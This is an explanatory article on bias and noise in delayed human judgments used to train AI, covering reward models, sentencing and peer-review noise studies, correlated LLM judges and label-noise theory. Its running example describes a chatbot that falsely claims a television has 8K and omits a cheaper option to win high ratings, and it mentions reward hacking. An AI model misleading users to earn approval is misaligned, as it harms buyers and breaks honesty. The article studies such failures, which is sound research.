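# Random and systematic error in delayed human judgments used to train AI

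## Delayed judgments as training targets, and two kinds of error in them

Developers rarely have a formula for good advice, so they train AI systems on people's opinions of the advice, usually given right after reading it. A delayed judgment comes well afterwards, when the person has seen how things turned out or has had time to check and think. Researchers have proposed training on these later judgments, or on a model's predictions of them when waiting is impractical. Later judgments still contain random errors, which vary from one judgment to the next and mostly average out, and systematic errors, which recur in the same kind of case and which a model can learn.

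Suppose a buyer asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends one and wrongly says it has 8K. The buyer is pleased and rates the chat 5 out of 5. After a month with the television, the buyer has learned that it doesn't have 8K and rates the same chat 2. The shop can't wait a month for every chat to be rated, so it fits a model to the late ratings it already has. Given only the transcript of this chat, the model predicts a rating of 2.8.

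A developer could train on any of these numbers, and the one it picks is the training target. The 5 is an immediate judgment. The 2 is a hindsight judgment, meaning a delayed judgment by an evaluator who has seen the outcome. An evaluator is whatever person, panel or model supplies the judgments for training. The 2.8 is a predicted judgment, which is a model's estimate of a delayed judgment that nobody has made. The developer cares about the advice's true utility, or how good it was for the buyer, and all three numbers can differ from it.

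The buyer is invented, but *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in ratings from real people. Online participants questioned a chatbot about products with hidden features and then decided whether to buy. Participants whose chatbot was trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, a quick substitute for the month of use, and the average rating fell to 2.65.

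A judgment can also be delayed to allow more deliberation, with no outcome to observe. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers how likely various political statements were to be true. Each volunteer had 30 seconds for a first answer, then 90 more to revise it, then another 360, with web searches allowed throughout. The plan was to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict the slow ones, which are expensive to collect. Finding the mistakes in a video lecture, for example, might take five hours of fact-checking, which makes it impractical to collect a million such evaluations.

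Predicted judgments are already in commercial use. YouTube says its recommendation system moved from counting clicks to counting watch time, and then added surveys that ask viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. Viewers don't fill in a survey for every video, so the company used the responses it had to train a model that predicts everyone's responses. It checks the predictions against some real responses that it keeps out of training. This check measures how well the model predicts survey answers, not whether the answers were right. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who reports being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

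### From judgments to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with labels from evaluators, who often compare two outputs and pick the better one because that is easier than scoring each on a scale. A large language model can also be the evaluator. In the training runs of Liang and colleagues, one played the customer and produced 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

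The developer then fits a reward model, which takes an output and returns a number. Write that number as r̂. A common way to fit it assumes that evaluators prefer output A to output B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(A) − r̂(B))).

The best fit gives A and B equal scores if evaluators choose A half the time, and scores A about one unit higher if they choose it 73% of the time. The formula doesn't include true utility, so a 73% preference for the chat with the false 8K claim raises its score exactly as much as it would if the claim were true. When evaluators give ratings instead of comparisons, the reward model moves toward the average rating for outputs of that kind.

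The last step trains the policy, the model that produces the outputs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The developer uses feedback to learn r̂, an estimate of a true reward function r that nobody can write down, and the policy maximises the expected reward according to r̂. Metz and colleagues add that a true r may not exist for matters of taste.

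Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation is the best known, and it produced the chatbot whose rating participants lowered from 3.74 to 2.65. So dropping the reward model does not protect the policy from bad labels.

Delayed judgments can be used as labels at the start of this process. A model that predicts delayed judgments can also serve as the reward model, in which case both the model's mistakes and the evaluators' mistakes affect the policy's training.

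### Bias and noise in five ratings

Suppose the television advice has a true value of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and five evaluators rate it after a month.

| Evaluator | Rating | Error | Squared error | Distance from mean rating | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +4 | 16 | +2 | 4 |
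| Mean | 6 | +2 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Bias is the average error, here 2. Noise is the spread of the errors around that average, as a standard deviation: the square root of 1.2, or about 1.1. The mean squared error (MSE) is 5.2, and it splits exactly:

MSE = bias² + noise² = 4 + 1.2 = 5.2.

The split works for any set of ratings. Each error can be written as b + d, where b is the bias, or average error, and d is that evaluator's departure from it. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². Because the departures average to zero, so does 2bd, and the mean squared error is b² plus the average of d². The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

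Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, their 2021 book with Kahneman, make the same point: the two contribute to overall error in exactly the same way. For a single judgment this is right. A defendant gets one sentence from one judge, and it hardly matters to the defendant whether the extra two years came from a harsh court system or an unlucky draw. Training is different, because a model learns from many labels at once. If n evaluators err independently, and the five above are typical of their pool, the expected squared error of their average rating is

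bias² + noise²/n.

That gives 5.2 for one evaluator, 4.24 for five and 4.012 for a hundred. No number of evaluators gets it below 4.

All five evaluators erred upward, so this is a shared error, meaning one that most of the pool makes in the same direction. The cause could be something that a month of use doesn't reveal. Perhaps the shop also sold a suitable television at half the price, and the chatbot never mentioned it.

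The table shows the bias for a single item, but biases on different items can cancel. Suppose a panel overrates confident advice by 2 points, underrates hedged advice by 2 points, and judges equal amounts of each. The panel's average error is zero, but a reward model that can distinguish confident from hedged text will still learn both mistakes. For training, systematic error must therefore be defined as error that depends on features of the case or the output, whatever its overall average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples, such as an AI annotator that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on certain styles of writing. Random error is error that the learner cannot predict from any of its inputs, and it averages to zero over many judgments.

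The 4 was stipulated, which is a larger simplification than it may seem. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the caveat in *Noise* that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error presupposes a true value. Noise can be measured without one, from several judgments of the same case. Liang and colleagues could calculate a true utility only because they had made up the products, whereas a real shop has no table of what its customers need. They scored a purchase that missed the buyer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the buyer paid.

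### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Evaluators disagree in more than one way. Sibony and Sunstein explain this with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. A smaller example, with two evaluators and three shopping chats, is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Laptop chat | Television chat | Phone chat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Ana is more generous than Ben. Her average is 6 and his is 4, each one point from their overall mean of 5. Differences between evaluators' averages are called level noise, and the squared level noise here is 1.

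If level were the whole story, Ana would be two points above Ben on every chat. The actual gaps are four, zero and two. Ben is especially hard on the laptop advice and no harder than Ana on the television advice. After subtracting the level difference, Ana is one point high on the laptop chat and one point low on the television chat, with Ben the mirror image. This remainder is pattern noise, and its average square is 4/6, or about 0.67. The total disagreement, taken as the average squared distance of each rating from its own chat's mean, is 1.67. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, state the general rule:

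system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

If Ana is asked about the laptop chat again late on a Friday, she might say 5 instead of 7. This variation within one person over time is called occasion noise, and mood, fatigue and even the weather can cause it. Sibony and Sunstein list it as a separate source of noise, while Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise. One pass through the table can't separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Only repeat ratings could show whether Ben dislikes the laptop advice or was having a bad afternoon.

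Published figures for pattern noise may not be comparable, because the formulas can differ. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) start from a formula that measures how much the average label varies from item to item. By that measure, evaluators who agree perfectly that 60 out of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not still produce pattern noise of about 0.49. Kejriwal and colleagues point out this problem and propose a replacement formula.

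*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) found differences in both level and pattern between reviewers who scored recordings of a deployed AI agent conducting job interviews. The paper models each score as the agent's state plus the reviewer's severity plus noise. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations below another, which is a difference in level. The gap also depended heavily on what they were scoring. It was 1.40 standard deviations for the agent's response delays and only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. Reviewers disagreed mostly on items that required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed much better on whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter overall was more lenient about flagging critical failures, so no single correction for strictness would have made the two reviewers' scores match.

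### Random relative to the pool and the learner

The same error can be random in one set-up and systematic in another, so we can't label each of these categories as harmless or harmful for training.

Ben's strictness can cause either random or systematic error, depending on who else is rating. If he is one of a hundred evaluators and chats are assigned at random, his low ratings mostly cancel against other evaluators' high ones. If he is the only evaluator, a model that predicts his later ratings will reproduce his harshness about laptop advice, and its output will be a biased estimate of what the advice was worth to other people. (If Ben is the customer, some of that harshness may be his actual taste, which is part of the true utility and not an error.) Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias can show up as statistical bias if people broadly share it, or as noise if it differs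 from person to person.

The job-interview data show how a change in the reviewer pool can look like a change in the system. A single reviewer scored every recording until late May 2026, when a stricter reviewer joined and took about half of each batch. The raw scores showed almost no trend over the whole period, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored each recording, the agent's improvement was 0.102 standard deviations a month. They could estimate how the agent's quality had changed, but could not determine which reviewer was right about its absolute level.

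The learner matters as much as the pool. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes a label as the item's true value plus an error, and warns that much of the machine-learning literature treats the error as purely random when it often has structure: some items are harder, some annotators less reliable, and the same annotator varies with circumstances. Whether a model picks up the structure depends on its inputs. Call the inputs x. A model that minimises squared error on ratings heads for the average rating given x, and so it also takes in the average *error* given x. The variance of the error splits accordingly:

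Var(error) = Var(average error given x) + average of Var(error given x).

The model can learn the part in the first term on the right. The rest is random as far as that model is concerned.

Suppose Ben rates one point too high in the morning and one point too low in the late afternoon, with equal numbers of ratings in each. If the time of rating is unrelated to the transcript, this error is random noise with a variance of 1 for a model that receives only the transcript. If the model also receives the hour, the error becomes completely predictable, and the developer could correct for it. The error is more harmful when the model doesn't receive the hour but does receive something correlated with it. For example, if long chats tend to reach Ben at the end of the day, his tiredness becomes a penalty on long chats, and nothing in the training data identifies tiredness as the cause.

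*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that an evaluator's state can bias judgments in a consistent direction on particular kinds of prompt, that evaluators working under the same conditions can share this bias, and that a reward model is likely to learn it.

A regularity also has to recur often enough for the learner to find it. Evans and colleagues had hoped to exploit similarities between people, as a film recommender does, but half of their volunteers answered five questions or fewer, and the differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Some volunteers may well have had stable quirks, but the available algorithms had too little data on each person to tell those quirks from random error. More data per person, or a better learner, could make the quirks detectable even if people's judgments stayed the same.

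Training can average out an error in a delayed judgment, copy it into the model, or amplify it once a policy is optimized to produce outputs that score well. Knowing that a judgment was delayed, or how often evaluators disagree, is not enough to determine which will happen.

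## How much experts disagree, and what disagreement cannot show

Experts can disagree even when they have time and a full file. Sentencing judges and reviewers of research papers can both read and think before deciding, and researchers have given the same cases to many of them to measure how much their decisions differ. The results give a rough idea of how much noise to expect in deliberate human judgments, but they can't reveal an error that all the experts share.

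### Fifty judges, the same defendants

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same presentence reports, the files on defendants that probation officers prepare for the judge. The judges received five reports a week for six weeks. The first twenty came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and together resembled the courts' usual caseload.

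In an extortion and racketeering case, the 45 sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. A few unusually harsh or lenient judges don't explain this range, since twelve sentences were for 15 years or more and twelve were for 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases when the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case were left out.

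Almost all the judges in the study were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others. In the terms used earlier, their disagreement was mostly pattern noise, perhaps with some occasion noise. Experience on the bench didn't bring judges closer to agreement.

Because these sentences were not imposed on anyone, Partridge and Eldridge accept that the judges probably took less care than usual. They doubt this matters much, because experienced judges showed about as much disagreement even on familiar kinds of crime.

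In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 federal judges across the country and asked them to sentence offenders in 16 invented robberies and frauds. Each description gave seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. In an analysis of 208 judges, the facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison time, and differences in the judges' average severity explained 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Judges giving different weight to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud, accounted for 22.8 of those 34 points. Level differences (in average severity) and pattern differences (in how judges weighed the facts) were therefore about the same size, so level differences played a bigger role than in the 1974 study.

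Much of the disagreement was also predictable. Judges' views on the purposes of punishment, their politics, their region and a few other characteristics accounted for about 40% of the variance in their average prison terms. Southern judges gave substantially longer sentences. If a developer recruited all its evaluators from one region and their shared severity was an error, the disagreement among them would not reveal it.

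Neither study asked a judge to sentence the same case twice. Clancy and colleagues use invented numbers to show what a repeat would add. Three judges sentence identical cases on three occasions, in years of prison:

| | First time | Second time | Third time | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge Z | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A researcher who visited only on the second occasion would conclude that Z is the harshest of the three. On the third occasion, Z and X would seem to agree perfectly, with Y far above both. The nine sentences have a variance of 1.78 around their mean of 4. Differences between the judges' averages contribute 0.67 of this and each judge's variation between occasions contributes 1.11, and neither figure could be calculated from a single visit.

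### Two committees and the same papers

Unlike the sentencing studies, peer review provides a later record to compare with the original judgment. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

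The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the figure counts these as agreements. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%, close to the 2014 rate.

For 24 of the papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. A developer who kept only unanimous labels would have kept both decisions. When the organisers later showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

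Some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof, or similar earlier work, that the other missed. Averaging the two verdicts as if the split were noise would dilute the better-informed one.

Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model to around 6,000 individual scores from 2014. It writes each score as a sum of three parts:

score = what reviewers have in common about the paper + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of that paper.

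The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in general leniency therefore mattered little, and about half of the variance in scores that remained after correcting for them came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence call the common part the paper's objective quality, but that part also includes any mistakes that reviewers tend to share.

Seven years after the conference, they compared the scores with each paper's citation count, which is a kind of delayed judgment by the whole field. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. For accepted papers, the reviewers' stated confidence predicted citations better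 than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. The second finding needs some caution because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even when the scores are informative. Citations also depend on fashion and on how many people work on a topic. The weak correlation between scores and citations shows that the early and late judgments differ, but not which was nearer to the paper's actual merit.

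### What an agreement statistic measures

The two committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, which sounds respectable. But each accepted only about 22.7% of them, and two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would agree 64.9% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34.

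A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The committees' kappa was about one third.

This formula doesn't include the correct decision, so a high kappa doesn't show that the decisions are good. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references, which would give a kappa of 1 even though the decisions would be worthless.

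Cortes and Lawrence conclude that if a committee is going to make errors anyway, inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones, which keep rejecting the same type of paper. The argument also applies to training, because a reward model can learn consistent errors.

Could a cleverer statistic detect a shared error from the ratings alone? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it could not. In a simplified form, write evaluator j's rating as

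r_j = q + e_j,

where q is the output's true quality and e_j is the evaluator's error. Now suppose that the true quality is really q + h, and that every evaluator's error is really e_j − h. The two changes cancel, so every rating stays exactly as it was. Three ratings of 6 are equally compatible with good advice that everyone judged correctly and with mediocre advice that everyone overrated by 2 points. To choose between these, someone needs information from outside the ratings, such as a measurement of the television's resolution, or an assumption about how the errors arise. (Remedies for shared error build on this.)

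### Averaging errors that move together

The proof concerns what ratings can reveal. A separate question is how much an average of them improves as evaluators join the panel.

In the earlier panel, the evaluators' shared 2-point errors on confident and hedged advice average zero and have a variance of 4. If each evaluator also makes personal errors, independent of everyone else's, with a variance of 6, then each evaluator's total error has a variance of 10. The errors of any two evaluators then have a correlation of 4/10, or 0.4.

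In general, let n evaluators each have error variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each covariance being ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets goes to zero and the first stays put. The variance tends to ρσ², so it reaches zero only if ρ is zero. As a fraction of one evaluator's variance:

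| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.467 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.406 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.4 |

Nine evaluators with ρ = 0.4 thus leave more than four times as much variance as nine independent ones. Another way to put it is to ask how many independent evaluators would do as well:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / 4.2 ≈ 2.1.

With this correlation (ρ = 0.4), the effective number of evaluators cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5, however many people the developer hires. In the example, averaging nine evaluators' judgments cuts the personal part of the variance from 6 to 0.67 but leaves the shared part at 4.

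Only the personal part of the error produces visible disagreement. If better instructions reduced its variance from 6 to 1, the evaluators would agree much more closely, and the developer might take this as a sign that the labels had become reliable, but the shared error would be as large as before. The correlation would double to 0.8, and the effective number would drop to 1.2, even though the panel's average would be slightly more accurate. The effective number can fall when the members get better because it measures how much a panel improves on one of its members.

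Correlation also misses a constant bias, because it only reflects how errors vary around their average.

### Panels of people and panels of models

Developers increasingly use several language models as a panel of judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, all from 2024 and 2025. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

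The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

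One objection to Kohli's result is that the human majority is sometimes wrong. If nine models all answer such an item correctly, they are counted as making nine identical mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference answer always looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. But such noise doesn't seem to explain most of Kohli's result. The nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired AI responses in which the better one is already established.

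Kohli also estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three such datasets, and suggests that the shortage of independence is specific to models. People may well be more independent than language models, but these figures can't establish it, for two reasons. The correct answer is defined as the majority view of the same people being tested, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. Kohli also drew ten labels at random from each item's pool instead of following ten individuals, which hides any errors that a particular person keeps repeating.

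Newer models are more accurate and even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Ten judges built from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |

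The majority figures count ties as wrong, which hurts the panel of ten. A larger number of effective votes is not a good reason to prefer the second panel. The strong models make fewer mistakes, but adding a second and third catches few of those that remain. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

Ignoring the dependence between votes can also make weak evidence look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and tested whether the panel of ten significantly favoured the better responses. In 28% of the sets, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for the dependence did not.

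### Working conditions as a source of shared error

Human evaluators can share an error without talking to each other. For example, they may all know how a decision turned out, which can distort their judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes another shared cause, the stress of the labelling work.

In its model, the usual preference formula depends on the evaluator's state. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a rested evaluator is indifferent between a practical answer and an emotionally validating one, and so picks the validating answer 50% of the time. A strained evaluator values the validating answer 2 units more than the practical one and picks it 88% of the time. If half of the labels come from strained evaluators, the validating answer wins 69% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.8 units higher.

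If strain is common and pushes preferences in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias in this example, even when each evaluator's strain is independent of everyone else's. If a bad week strains a whole team, the labels also become correlated, and the effective number of evaluators falls. Checking that evaluators agree would not remove the bias in either case.

The paper presents a model and a hypothesis. It doesn't measure strain in evaluators or show that strain changes their preferences. It suggests that strain could carry over when workers alternate between moderating disturbing content and ranking chatbot answers, but acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and much less from ranking. It offers five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study.

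Outsiders would struggle to run the direct test. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the evaluator and usually omit how long that person had been working and what they had read beforehand.

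## What a model learns from labels that are sometimes wrong

A model can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. This depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. Label-noise theory, a branch of machine learning that dates from the 1980s, analyzes the effects of several kinds of error. It deals mostly with yes-or-no labels, so suppose that buyers rate the shopping chatbot's advice after a month as either good or bad.

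### Mistakes that fall at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, assume that every label has the same probability η of being wrong, regardless of the case or the other labels, and that η is below one half. The learner has a list of candidate rules for telling good advice from bad, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Take a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

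disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. If η is 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 34%. With enough data, the correct rule therefore fits the labels best, even though 30% of them are wrong.

The noise has narrowed the gap between these two rules from 10 points to 4. Chance variation in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)²:

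| Share of wrong labels (η) | Labels needed, relative to none wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | about 6 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 2,500 times |

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that this rate of growth can't be improved much. At η = 0.5 the labels are completely random, so no amount of data helps.

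More data doesn't restore the original probabilities, though. A textbook chapter, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, uses the relation

noisy probability = η + (1 − 2η) × true probability,

which pulls every probability toward one half. Suppose error-free evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which a reward model would record as a gap of 2 units. With η = 0.3, A wins only 65% of the comparisons and the gap shrinks to about 0.6. The order of the two answers survives, and a developer who knows η can recover the 88% by running the formula backwards.

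### Good and bad advice with different error rates

Buyers may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose 40% of the buyers who got good advice call it bad, perhaps because the television later broke, while only 10% of those who got bad advice call it good. A transcript often leaves some doubt about the advice, so let p be the probability that it was good, given the transcript. The share of buyers who call it good is

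0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p,

which is above one half only if p is above 0.8. A model that learns the likelier label will therefore reject advice with a 70% chance of being good. More data makes the model's cut-off settle more exactly on 0.8, when it should be 0.5. (If transcripts always settled the matter, so that p was 0 or 1, the lopsided errors would do no lasting harm.)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L(y) be the loss if the true label is y, let y′ be the opposite label, and let ρ(y) be the rate at which evaluators mislabel cases that are truly y. When the observed label is y, the corrected loss is

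[(1 − ρ(y′)) L(y) − ρ(y) L(y′)] / (1 − ρ(good) − ρ(bad)).

With the rates above, this comes to:

- 1.8 L(good) − 0.8 L(bad) for a label of "good"
- 1.2 L(bad) − 0.2 L(good) for a label of "bad"

When advice really was good, buyers call it good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time, so the weighted average of the two lines is exactly L(good). The same calculation for bad advice gives L(bad), so on average the model trains as if the labels were correct. The corrected loss varies more from label to label than the ordinary loss, so the model needs more data, especially as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1.

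Natarajan and colleagues also prove that a simpler fix works, which is to weight mistakes on the two labels differently. In the example, the weights would be 0.65 for cases labelled good and 0.35 for cases labelled bad. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods classified more than 88% of cases correctly. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* describes two ways to extend loss correction to more than two classes.

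The theorems assume that the developer knows the error rates. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead tuned the rates on data they had set aside. To estimate these rates, a shop would probably need a sample of chats in which it knew whether the advice was good, and it would have to hope that buyers err at the same rates on the other chats.

### Error rates that depend on the case

That hope is often unrealistic, since some advice is harder to judge. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the error rate vary from case to case. Call it f(x) for case x, and assume that on any one case evaluators are as likely to mistake good for bad as bad for good. Then

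share of "good" labels − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (p − 1/2).

If f(x), the chance that the label on x is wrong, is below one half everywhere, the more likely label is always the right one, and enough data will reveal it. How much accuracy a model could lose on the true labels depends on the highest value of f(x). If that value is 0.45, a model that falls 1 point short of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels could fall up to 10 points short on the true ones.

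Ranking outputs is harder than sorting them into good and bad. Suppose one piece of advice has an 80% chance of being good and is easy to check, so evaluators mislabel it 5% of the time. Another has a 90% chance of being good but is hard to check, so they mislabel it 30% of the time. Evaluators will call the first one good 77% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would rank the worse advice higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix the order. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if, roughly speaking, errors are most common on the cases closest to even odds. The example breaks that condition because evaluators make more errors on the second piece of advice, which is further from even odds.

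### Where most evaluators are wrong

When the chance of a wrong label, f(x), is above one half for some cases, the learner can't even classify cases correctly. In an example from Angluin and Laird, evaluators mislabel 10% of cases 60% of the time and the rest 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong, but a rule that misclassifies only that 10% of cases disagrees with 47.2% of labels, so the learner picks the wrong rule.

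A less extreme version shows what extra data does. Suppose evaluators are right 80% of the time on nine chats out of ten. In the tenth, the chatbot has failed to mention a much cheaper television, and 70% of evaluators call this bad advice good because they never find out. The developer collects several independent labels for each chat and trains on the majority label:

| Labels per chat | Wrong on ordinary chats | Wrong on chats with the hidden flaw | Wrong overall |
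|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 83.7% | 13.6% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Extra labels remove almost all the error on ordinary chats but increase it on chats with the hidden flaw. Overall error falls at first, which hides that increase. A developer who tested the model against fresh majority labels would eventually see a perfect score.

Any model that learns what most evaluators say will therefore have an error rate of at least 10 percent. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that other ways of learning from the same labels can't do much better in the worst case. For each case, they measure how much of the true signal the labels preserve, which is zero where the most likely label is wrong. If a fraction ε of cases has no signal, no method using yes-or-no labels can guarantee an error less than ε/2 above what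 is unavoidable with clean labels. Even achieving ε/2 would require knowing which cases these are and guessing at random on them. Ordinary training that ignores the noise adds at most ε to the unavoidable error, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

The same theory explains why many wrong labels can be harmless. With ten classes and clear-cut cases, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong as long as the correct one remains the most common for every case. Zhu and colleagues studied photographs labelled by humans. In the noisiest set of labels, 40% were wrong, but they estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs. A simple classifier, using features that another model had learned without these labels, got 95.7% of test images right without noise correction. A large network trained from scratch lost accuracy as the noise rose, because it memorised individual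 wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

For yes-or-no labels, these results also help in judging how much a delay improves the labels. If most buyers were fooled by the false 8K claim at first and most know better after a month of use, waiting that month helps a great deal in those chats. It doesn't lower the error floor in the chats about the overpriced television if most buyers still don't know it was overpriced.

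To get its error below the floor set by noisy labels, a model needs information from outside those labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a lower bound on error that is proportional to the noise level, and cite it as a reason to include some clean data. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, first train a model on many weak labels to learn which features matter, then use n correct labels to learn how those features predict the right answer. Under their assumptions, the remaining error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, if the number of weak labels grows as n². Ignoring constants, 100 correct labels would then reduce the remaining error as much as 10,000 would at the usual rate.

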